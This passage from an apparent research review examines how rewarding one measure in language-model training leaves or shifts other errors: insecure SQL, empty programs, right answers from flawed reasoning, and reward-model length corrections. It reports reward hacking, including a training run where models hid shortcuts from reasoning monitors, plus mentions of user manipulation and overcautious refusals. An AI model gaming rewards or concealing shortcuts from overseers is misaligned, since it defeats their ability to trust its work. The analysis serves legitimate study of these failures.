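| SafeSQL, 7B | 64.7% → 87.1% | 91% → 4% | 50 → 3 |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 12.8% → 73.2% | 29% → 12% | 6 → 14 |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28.0% → 76.8% | 39% → 27% | 18 → 34 |
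| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 29.9% → 78.0% | 37% → 37% | 18 → 47 |
| APPS+, 0.5B | 19.7% → 25.0% | 25% → 30% | 26 → 39 |
| APPS+, 3B | 49.9% → 56.1% | 20% → 20% | 51 → 59 |
| APPS+, 7B | 59.0% → 66.7% | 18% → 18% | 56 → 63 |

The SafeSQL results show clear displacement at all three sizes. Training can change which tasks a model solves, and the secure share would fall if the newly solved tasks were harder to solve securely, but this can't explain the 7B model's drop. Before training, the model wrote 50 programs that were both secure and functional. If it had kept solving those tasks as safely as before, at least 50 of its 74 functional programs after training, or 68%, would have been secure. Only three were, so it must have stopped writing secure solutions to tasks it had previously solved securely.

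The total number of errors also rose. Of the 7B model's 85 programs, training reduced the number that failed their tests from 30 to 11 but raised the number that were insecure from 10 to 80.

The 7B model shows residual error on SecCodePLT+. After training, it solved more than twice as many tasks, but the share of its working programs that were secure stayed at 37%. That share is an average over 17 kinds of weakness, so some kinds could have become more common and others less.

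The share of functional programs that were secure fell for the two smaller models on SecCodePLT+, but this is much weaker evidence of displacement. Both models produced more secure, functional programs after training, so the smaller share could come entirely from newly solved tasks. The untrained 0.5B model also had only 21 functional programs, six of them secure, so chance could explain much of the drop.

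Few maintainability errors remained on APPS+ for the 3B and 7B models, and the 0.5B model's small improvement could be due to chance. But functional performance changed much less on APPS+ than on the other datasets, so there was less opportunity for training to change anything else.

### Why did database queries become less secure?

Training should increase off-target errors if they are more common in the outputs it rewards. On SafeSQL, 50 of the untrained 7B model's 75 secure programs were functional (67%), compared with five of its 10 insecure ones, so insecure code was less common among the functional programs. Taken at face value, this suggests that rewarding functional programs would make the model's code slightly more secure.

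But this compares programs written for different tasks, and as with the easy and hard pictures earlier, only differences between possible answers to the same task matter. Insecure queries may have passed more often than secure ones within each task. One possible reason is that parameterized queries are easier to get wrong in ways that crash the program. It fails if the number of question marks doesn't match the number of values, and a question mark can't stand for a column name. A crash lowers the reward by a full point, so a model that sometimes makes these mistakes would learn to paste the values into the query instead. Sampling many programs for each task from the untrained model would test this explanation, but Yao and colleagues don't report such a test.

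The share of SafeSQL programs that were secure ranged from 46% to 88% across the three models before training, and from 5% to 8% afterwards. The models seem to have converged on the same insecure way of writing queries, which the tests did not penalize.

The 7B model could write code that was functional without being insecure. When Yao and colleagues rewarded both passing tests and security, it wrote 73 functional programs out of 85, one fewer than when they rewarded only passing tests, and the analyzer found no flaw in any of its programs.

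### Can the analyzer's verdicts be trusted?

Yao and colleagues used the same analyzer to reward the models and to evaluate them. A model trained this way could learn to avoid whatever the analyzer flags without writing more secure code. The tests-only runs don't have this problem because their reward didn't depend on the analyzer.

Some of the flaws the analyzer reports could still be false alarms, which are more likely because Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few flaws as possible. If training led the models to adopt a safe style that the analyzer wrongly flags, the result would look like displacement.

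Another of their experiments makes this less likely for SafeSQL. They trained models with security tests, which run the program, instead of the analyzer's verdicts. The analyzer then accepted 82% to 89% of the resulting SafeSQL programs, so the two methods have broadly similar criteria for a secure query. On SecCodePLT+ it accepted only 34% to 47%, so the criteria are rather different there.

There is reason to be more cautious about the gains from rewarding the analyzer's verdict. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trained 3B and 7B models from the same family with REAL's analyzer and unit tests, then evaluated them with separate tests of function and security. The 7B model passed both kinds of test on 57% of tasks and the 3B model on 39%. The 3B model's pass rate eventually fell while its training reward kept rising. Because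 the pass rate combines function and security, the decline doesn't show which of the two got worse.

### Rewarding only the analyzer's verdict

The analyzer-only runs reverse the experiment by training against security or maintainability flaws and not against functional errors. In early runs on another dataset, the models produced programs that were empty or contained only comments, so the analyzer had no flaws to find. The nearly empty captions avoided errors in the same way, by leaving content out. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes the same risk and adds a reward for keeping a program close to its original length.

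In the main experiment, the effect on function depended heavily on the model's size.

| Functional programs, untrained → analyzer only | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL (85 tasks) | 35 → 30 | 51 → 47 | 55 → 54 |
| SecCodePLT+ (164 tasks) | 21 → 12 | 46 → 26 | 49 → 56 |
| APPS+ (519 tasks) | 102 → 23 | 259 → 242 | 306 → 293 |

The smallest model lost more than three quarters of its working programs on APPS+. The 7B model lost very few on any dataset and gained seven working programs on SecCodePLT+. Yao and colleagues write that the analyzer-only reward made code safer but less functional. That is true compared with the tests-only runs, but most of the 7B model's functional errors were already present before training.

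The penalty for programs that don't run may partly explain why programs kept working, since it discourages crashes even when no test affects the reward. Larger models may also have more ways to remove a flaw without breaking the program, although the experiment doesn't test this.

Kadam examined a related method without training, in which a model revises its code after seeing an analyzer's findings. For each of four models, this removed more than 60% of the maintainability problems the analyzer counted. But an AI judge rated the revised code as less readable and maintainable than code chosen from several samples at the same cost, so the benefit didn't extend to qualities the analyzer doesn't check.

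### Fast programs and correct programs

A similar calculation is possible for speed. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to write fast programs and compared several rewards on 306 test tasks. In the table, a correct program is "slow" if it doesn't run faster than the task's simple baseline program.

| Reward | Correct programs | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
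| None (untrained) | 11.1% | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| Run time only | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Correctness and speed, with partial credit | 54.6% | 15.0% |

After training for correctness alone, 56 of the model's 153 correct programs were slow, compared with nine of 34 before training. This rise of about 10 percentage points is only weak evidence that errors moved from correctness to speed. The difference could easily be chance, because the untrained model wrote so few correct programs, and the many newly solved tasks may have been harder to speed up. The comparison with a model also rewarded for speed is firmer. That model solved a similar number of tasks, but only 25 of its 167 correct programs were slow. Rewarding correctness alone therefore left many slow programs that a different reward could have prevented, whether or not it created any.

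Rewarding speed can make programs less correct. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports that using test inputs that better separate fast programs from slow ones made programs faster but could make them less correct, especially when the tests covered little of what a program should do. A program can save time by skipping a case that no test checks. Correctness also fell noticeably late in training with the GRPO algorithm, while another algorithm, RLOO, preserved it better.

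Kadam tested more directly whether a reward for correct, clean code slows programs down. He trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with a reward for passing tests without any analyzer findings, so speed was not rewarded. He then compared each trained model with its untrained version, using the best of four samples from each. Across three speed measures for each model, the trained model was measurably better in two of the six comparisons and measurably worse in none. Both improvements were in measures based on running time. A count of processor instructions, which is much less noisy, showed no clear change. The result is best described as residual error, with perhaps a little spillover.

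Kadam also compared 13 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Models that solved more contest problems also wrote more secure and maintainable code, with correlations of at least 0.90 in absolute value. Their programs were hardly any faster, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.15 on two speed measures. The security result is the opposite of what we would expect if better test performance usually came at the expense of security. However, the models differ in size, data and much else, and their developers may have rewarded security as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on tests.

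### How often do studies look?

Experiments like these are rare. Kadam surveyed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more secure, faster or easier to maintain. He used AI models to screen the papers and extract their results, which he then reviewed. Only 70 studies (11%) measured at least one of these three qualities besides the one they aimed to improve. Of the 124 studies that trained the model, 15 did so, while 114 measured correctness.

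For most methods, nobody knows whether making code more secure also made it slower, or whether making it faster made it harder to maintain. Kadam's review also covers only methods that aim at one of these qualities, so it provides little evidence about training for correctness alone, as in REAL's tests-only runs.

Measuring a second quality isn't enough if every program gets the same score on it. Sijwali and Saha trained a small code model with a reward weighted 60% on function and 40% on security, as measured by Bandit, a Python code analyzer. They evaluated four versions of the model on 20 prompts each. Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, so every version received a perfect security score, including the one that had no reinforcement learning.

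That score can't show that the reward prevented insecure code, because there was none to prevent. It also can't rule out displacement, because contest problems rarely involve databases, passwords or files and so give a program few opportunities to be insecure. Most of the programs also didn't work, and in the best version only one of the 20 passed any tests. A cruder search for risky patterns found more of them in that version, but Sijwali and Saha attribute this to its longer and more varied programs. They call the study a pilot and say it needs more prompts and broader security checks.

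The results also depend on the analyzer. In one comparison of two analyzers that Kadam cites, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17% of the same code. Studies therefore need to use the same analyzer before and after training.

### What maintainers think of patches that pass

The people who maintain a software project can notice problems that tests and analyzers miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing who or what had written each one. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

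Maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the original problem. The last two are functional errors, so the tests missed some of the errors they were supposed to detect.

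METR's results show how many errors tests miss, but not whether training moved errors from one kind to another. The study doesn't compare the same model before and after training on tests, and its models differ in many other ways.

METR found that maintainers would accept about the same share of patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Fewer of Opus's patches failed the tests, but more failed only because of poor code quality. This shift doesn't by itself show migration, because METR counted any patch that failed the tests as a test failure and didn't record its style. When a model fixes the functional error in a badly written patch, the patch moves from the test failures to the quality failures, even if its style is as bad as before.

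Reviewers may also judge code differently when they know that an AI wrote it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said that, without further explanation, they would be less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, even when both had passed automated checks. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. These answers measure trust, not the number of errors. METR kept knowledge of authorship from affecting its reviewers' judgments by hiding who wrote the code.

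Newer models seem to fall short more on security than on style. Kadam found that leading models' pass rates on SusVibes, a benchmark based on real software projects, were 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests. FrontierCode adds a code-quality rubric to its functional tests, and including it lowered leading models' scores by only 1 to 8 points. However, an AI model applied the rubric, and a project's maintainers might be stricter.

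## Does rewarding correct final answers leave or create errors in the reasoning?

Language models usually solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning and then giving an answer. A program can easily compare the answer with the known one, but it can't easily check the steps, so many developers reward only correct final answers. This training targets wrong answers, and a mistake in the reasoning is off-target if the answer is still correct.

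### Right answers from wrong steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a wrong method that reaches the right answer. A model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the top and the bottom. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. A reward based on the final answer gives the first solution full credit.

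Researchers often count reasoning errors only among solutions with the right answer, because comparing answers already exposes the other failures:

reasoning error rate = (right answers with at least one wrong step) / (all right answers).

Like the secure share of functional programs, this rate can change just because training changes which problems the model solves.

### An early test with human judges

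Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured errors in both the final answers and the reasoning of a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One version of the model was trained to imitate solutions written by people, which teaches the steps as well as the answer. A second version had this training and was then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. A third was given five worked examples and otherwise trained only on such solutions of its own.

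The model generated 96 solutions to each test problem. Uesato and colleagues then randomly picked one of the solutions that reached the most common answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewarding right answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Rewarding right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |

Uesato and colleagues deliberately chose an especially bad example from the third version. The problem asks how many face masks someone uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

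Adding the answer reward after imitation barely changed the reasoning error rate, which went from 11.4% to 12.1%. Annotators checked 200 right answers from each version, so the increase amounts to one or two solutions, and Uesato and colleagues note that it isn't statistically significant. Over all problems, the share with both a right answer and sound steps rose from about 69% to 70%. The reward seems to have left errors in the reasoning rather than created them, although the test was too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

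The third version made many more reasoning errors than the first, even though their final answers were about equally good. Two models with similar scores on final answers can therefore differ a lot in how they reach them. We can't tell whether the answer reward created the third version's errors, because Uesato and colleagues didn't measure its reasoning before the reward training.

Even the human judgments were uncertain. Two annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. For the imitation model, both found a mistake in 4.8% of solutions and at least one did in 18.0%, so they disagreed about nearly three quarters of the solutions that either of them marked as flawed. The 11.4% in the table is the average of the two annotators' rates.

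Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its training data contained no judgments about individual steps, yet its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with the correctness of the final answers only 77%. The researchers suggest that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself.

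They then used this reward model's score, instead of the answers themselves, to train the version that hadn't imitated human solutions. The reasoning error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the same kind of reward model choosing the final solutions in both cases. A reward built only from final answers can therefore penalize bad reasoning too. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be easier in mathematics, where wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour may improve the measured result, for example if a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

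### Does an answer reward favour sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers also makes sound reasoning more common. Let p be the share of a model's solutions to a problem that have sound reasoning, a the probability that a solution with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and b the probability that one with flawed reasoning does.

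With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is p·a + (1 − p)·b. In GRPO with a large group, the average advantage (the reward minus the group's average, before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation) is

(1 − p)(a − b) for sound reasoning,

−p(a − b) for flawed reasoning.

If sound reasoning reaches the correct final answer more often than flawed reasoning does, training on average makes sound reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely. Suppose 30% of solutions are sound, and 90% of sound solutions and 20% of flawed ones reach the correct answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the average reward is 0.41, so sound solutions have an average advantage of 0.49 and flawed ones of −0.21.

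But a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer has an advantage of 0.59, the same as a sound solution that reaches it. The table applies the reweighting formula to 100 solutions in this example, assuming the model can set the probability of every solution separately. It shows them before training and after a reward strong enough to remove every wrong answer.

| Solution | Before | After |
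|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 27 | 66 |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 14 | 34 |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | 3 | 0 |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 56 | 0 |

The number of solutions with flawed reasoning falls from 70 to 34 out of 100, as the theorem predicts. But the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at 34%. Because more answers are now correct, the number of solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning more than doubles, from 14 to 34. Someone who checks only the answers would see accuracy rise from 41% to 100% and couldn't detect the flawed reasoning.

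Wen and colleagues expect b to fall during training, as the model makes fewer lucky mistakes. Their theorem doesn't prove this, and in the example b rises from 0.2 to 1 because the flawed solutions with wrong answers disappear. If right answers become a more reliable sign of sound reasoning in practice, it must be because a real model can't adjust each solution separately. Training on many problems could favour a sound method because it helps with many of them, while a lucky mistake may help with only one.

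They also acknowledge that a may not always exceed b. A model may have learned an association earlier in training that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons, and the reward could then strengthen that association.

### Counting only sound solutions

Pass@K, a common measure of problem solving, is the probability that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one solution with both a right answer and correct reasoning. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written steps before the answer. If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, then

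CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose four of eight solutions have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning. Two solutions chosen at random include a right answer 79% of the time, but they include the sound solution only 25% of the time.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with rewards for correct final answers, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With enough attempts, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on both the 2024 and 2025 competitions, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it showed no improvement on a set that included many physics questions.

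One of the untrained model's solutions shows how it could reach right answers without sound reasoning. In the problem, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. For each number of blue corners, the model counted the colourings that work.

| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
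|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

The model missed 24 colourings across two cases and counted 24 too many in another, so the total was right. With enough attempts, some coincidences like this are likely, and Pass@K counts each as a success.

CoT-Pass@K can still improve just because the model finds more right answers, whether their reasoning is sound or flawed, as in the table of 100 solutions. The share of right answers that have sound reasoning is more informative. Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves and tracked this share on the training problems. On average it rose steadily, both for problems that the untrained model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and for harder ones. The rise on the easier problems is good evidence of spillover, since the model could already solve them and the reward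 never depended on the steps.

After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained faulty reasoning. On the harder problems, the share of answers that were right grew faster than the share of right answers that had sound reasoning.

The judge in these experiments was another language model, with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each solution and reported separate results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. If the judge wrongly accepted 20% of flawed solutions at random each time, fewer than 1% of flawed solutions would pass all three checks. But if it consistently overlooked a certain kind of flaw, repeating the check wouldn't help. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest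 problems and found them fairly reliable, though not infallible. The verdicts weren't part of the reward, so training couldn't directly teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Answers that appear without a derivation

Mang and colleagues studied flawed reasoning in a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, trained only on right answers. Four annotators sorted the flaws in its solutions into six kinds. In a "miracle step", the model follows steps that lead nowhere and then writes down the correct result. Other kinds include coincidences, such as the one with 16/64, and claims that a pattern always holds after testing only a few cases.

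To test whether the model could reach answers without reasoning, the researchers had it give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws. For comparison, 64 different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 6% of the time.

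Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some answers in earlier training, although they say the evidence is only a correlation. If so, b would be high for those problems, because the model would reach the right answer whether or not its steps made sense. Rewarding correct answers would then do little to favour sound reasoning over flawed.

They also trained the same model with a different reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking guide (a rubric) for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions with it. Here is how often four of the six flaws appeared in right answers after each kind of training.

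| Flaw | Example | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct result with no derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Harmless mistake | Finding −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 67 | 118 |

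The rubric reward cut miracle steps by 71%, so many of the flaws that remained after answer-only training were avoidable. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. But the main comparison doesn't include the model before either kind of training, so it can't show whether the answer reward made miracle steps more common, less common or neither.

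Harmless mistakes increased by three quarters with the rubric reward, but this may not be displacement. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to more detailed reasoning, since longer solutions have more steps where mistakes can occur. The model trained with the rubric also reached more right answers, so it had more solutions in which a mistake could be counted as harmless. The number of mistakes per step would help show whether errors were displaced, but the figures given are numbers of solutions with mistakes. It is also unclear whether harmless mistakes were outside the reward's target, since the sample rubric that Gemini received gives credit for calculations without errors.

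Gemini also judged the solutions. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts (F1 score of 0.90), and the experts' checks found no bias towards the model trained with the rubric. But Gemini had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train the reward model, so if it consistently missed some kind of flaw, the reward and the evaluation could both miss it. The reward model was less accurate than Gemini, and 17.6% of the correct answers it gave full marks still had flawed reasoning.

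More capable models from 2025 made similar mistakes. Mang and colleagues took 32 problems that their model, trained by rewarding correct final answers, had solved only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to other models. Four of GPT-5's 29 right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were selected this way, these rates don't apply to mathematics in general, and newer models may do better.

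Wen and colleagues' results are compatible with these findings. Rewarding correct answers can make sound reasoning more common but still leave many flawed solutions, and rewarding the steps would reduce their number. Neither study shows that rewarding answers made a model's reasoning worse overall.

### Seeing and inferring

When a model reasons about an image, it can misread the image or draw a wrong conclusion from what it read. Suppose two bars in a chart stand at 40 and 25, and a question asks for the difference. A model that reads both bars correctly but adds them answers 65, and a reward for correct final answers penalizes that mistake. A model that misreads the bars as 50 and 35 still gets the correct answer of 15, so the reward misses its mistake.

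The reward does penalize some misreadings. For example, if the model misreads only one bar, it gets the difference wrong. How strongly the reward favours accurate seeing depends on the same gap between a and b. Suppose solutions reach the right answer 80% of the time when the model reads the picture correctly and 70% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because the text of the question gives most of the necessary information. The gap is then only 10 percentage points. If correct inference leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty inference only 10%, the gap is 80 points, so the reward favours correct inference much more strongly than accurate seeing.

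Training could even increase errors of seeing if a model got more right answers by relying on the text than by trying to read a difficult diagram. To detect this, a study would have to check the model's statements about the diagram separately from its conclusions, even when the final answer is right.

Sorting only the wrong answers by cause wouldn't be enough, since perception errors can become a larger share of the failures just because inference errors have become rarer. The same problem arises with the types of error in captions.

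### Training on the written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high reward) became 61% less frequent, but signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so this is a measured case of errors moving into a category that the pressure didn't reach.

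## Can the usual tests of a fix tell removal from displacement?

Someone who checked only the penalized words in Google's training run would have concluded that shortcuts had become rarer. Developers risk a similar mistake when they correct a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses that no program can check. Reward models learn biases from those preferences, such as scoring longer responses higher regardless of content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on removing such biases.

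A common correction estimates how much a feature such as length adds to a reward model's score and subtracts that amount. The developer then checks on a fixed set of responses whether the corrected scores still rise with length and still rank good responses above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such tests can't show whether the correction removed a bias or led the model trained on those scores into a different one.

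### What else a length penalty changed

In their length-penalty experiment, described earlier, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with a public reward model of 8 billion parameters. The full reward was

r = r_RM − λ · (tokens / 100),

where r_RM is the reward model's score and λ is 0, 4 or 8. For each λ, the table gives the average of four runs.

| | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
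|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers that became wrong after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

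For each trivia question, the model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right. The fifth row is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that these probabilities were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Every run used the same 1,000 trivia questions, so these accuracies are already rates per opportunity. The share of questions the model failed to answer correctly rose from 44% with no penalty to 59% with the largest penalty. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points with no penalty and by 43 with the largest. This gap grew mainly because accuracy fell, which accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, while higher confidence accounts for the other 4.

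Comparison with the λ = 0 runs links these changes to the penalty rather than to reinforcement learning itself, which earlier work had associated with a more assertive tone.

The size of the effect is less certain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52. This is below the interval at λ = 0 (0.53 to 0.58), but the loss could be anywhere from small to very large. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be noise. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up right answers when a user questioned them, did not change significantly. The original model already gave up 65% of these answers, which left limited room for an increase.

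Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging because hedges take up words, and that reward models tend to prefer confident answers. They didn't directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. Their account explains the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy, because dropping a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong. They also didn't count refusals, so some of the lost accuracy could come from questions the model declined to answer.

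A length penalty may have other side effects in other models. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier test of the same kind of penalty on three larger models, where the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. That test gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

### Sorting the outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies. One, π, results from training with the original reward, and the other, π′, from training with the corrected reward. If R is the true quality of a response and φ_j is some feature that the correction didn't target, the two measurements are

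ΔJ = E_π′[R] − E_π[R],

Δ_j = E_π′[φ_j] − E_π[φ_j].

Only "spurious" features count, meaning those that add no information about a response's quality once we know the prompt and the response's other features.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Bias substitution, neutral |
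| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution, harmful |

Overcorrection can happen because some long answers are better, since they contain more information. A length penalty can remove that information without strengthening any other bias.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, treating confidence as the other feature and trivia accuracy as the measure of quality. If they had used multiple-choice accuracy instead, measured quality would have stayed the same and the substitution would have looked neutral. The classification therefore depends on which measure stands in for true quality.

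### Four models with the same test result

Let R̃ be the learned reward, M(R̃) the corrected one, Φ the list of features and μ the fixed set of responses used for testing. The first theorem concerns any score that depends only on the joint distribution of

( R̃, M(R̃), R, Φ ) under μ.

The usual tests score the corrected reward on a set of responses, using ranking accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, or any combination of such scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that there are four reference policies for which all these scores are identical, even if the tester knows the true quality R of every response in the set, but for which training with the corrected reward has different outcomes: successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection.

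Their proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can think of as its length, confidence and quality, each measured as a difference from the average. The true reward is quality alone. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length. In the test set, the three numbers vary independently.

In the reference policy, each feature has variance 1, and length may have covariance ρ with confidence and σ with quality. All the distributions are normal, so training shifts each feature's average by exactly its covariance with the reward, divided by β, which is a special case of the covariance formula. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −ρ/β and average quality by −σ/β. With β = 1, the four cases are as follows.

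| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same test set, so scores computed from it cannot differ between rows. The rows differ in how length correlates with the other features in the responses the model itself tends to write.

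Confidence falls in two of these rows. The learned reward had been pushing confidence up, so correcting one bias also weakened another, which is closer to spillover than to displacement. Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts a change in either direction. The proof also works with ρ = −0.5, where longer responses are less confident because they hedge more. Removing length then raises confidence, as in the experiment.

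The second theorem is that measurements on the outputs of both trained policies are enough to distinguish the outcomes. It follows almost directly from the definitions, since ΔJ and Δ_j are averages over those outputs. Making the measurements is harder, because someone has to judge the true quality of new responses, and developers use reward models to avoid that work.

The first theorem has an exception when the test responses come from the reference policy and β is known. A developer can then weight each response by exp(r/β), as in the reweighting formula, and estimate both measurements without training anything. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model mostly writes responses that the reference policy rarely produced.

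Fixed tests can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of noise and then optimized a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several samples, and 0.61 with the results of PPO training. A reward model that does better on the benchmark will often, but not always, train a better policy.

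Ranking tests also can't detect a change in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Subtracting a feature usually changes how widely the scores are spread, so a correction may simply make the training weaker or stronger. If the spread shrinks, the trained model stays closer to its starting point, and a developer could mistake that for a successful correction.

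The same reasoning applies to penalties on errors. Two developers might train different captioning models with the same object checker, whose accuracy was measured on a single collection of captions. Whether colour errors rise in each model depends on how often its own captions combine real objects with wrong colours, and the checker's accuracy on the collection does not measure that.

### Two published corrections

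Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing corrections for length on five reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Fein and colleagues find and remove a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long from short responses to the same prompt.

A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Across all the responses to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so by the usual test it had almost eliminated the length bias.

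But when a reward model chooses a response, it compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In the table, a win rate above 50% means the corrected reward model picked better responses than the uncorrected one, according to a judge that adjusts for length.

| Reward model | Correlation with length within prompts | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing the direction |
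|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
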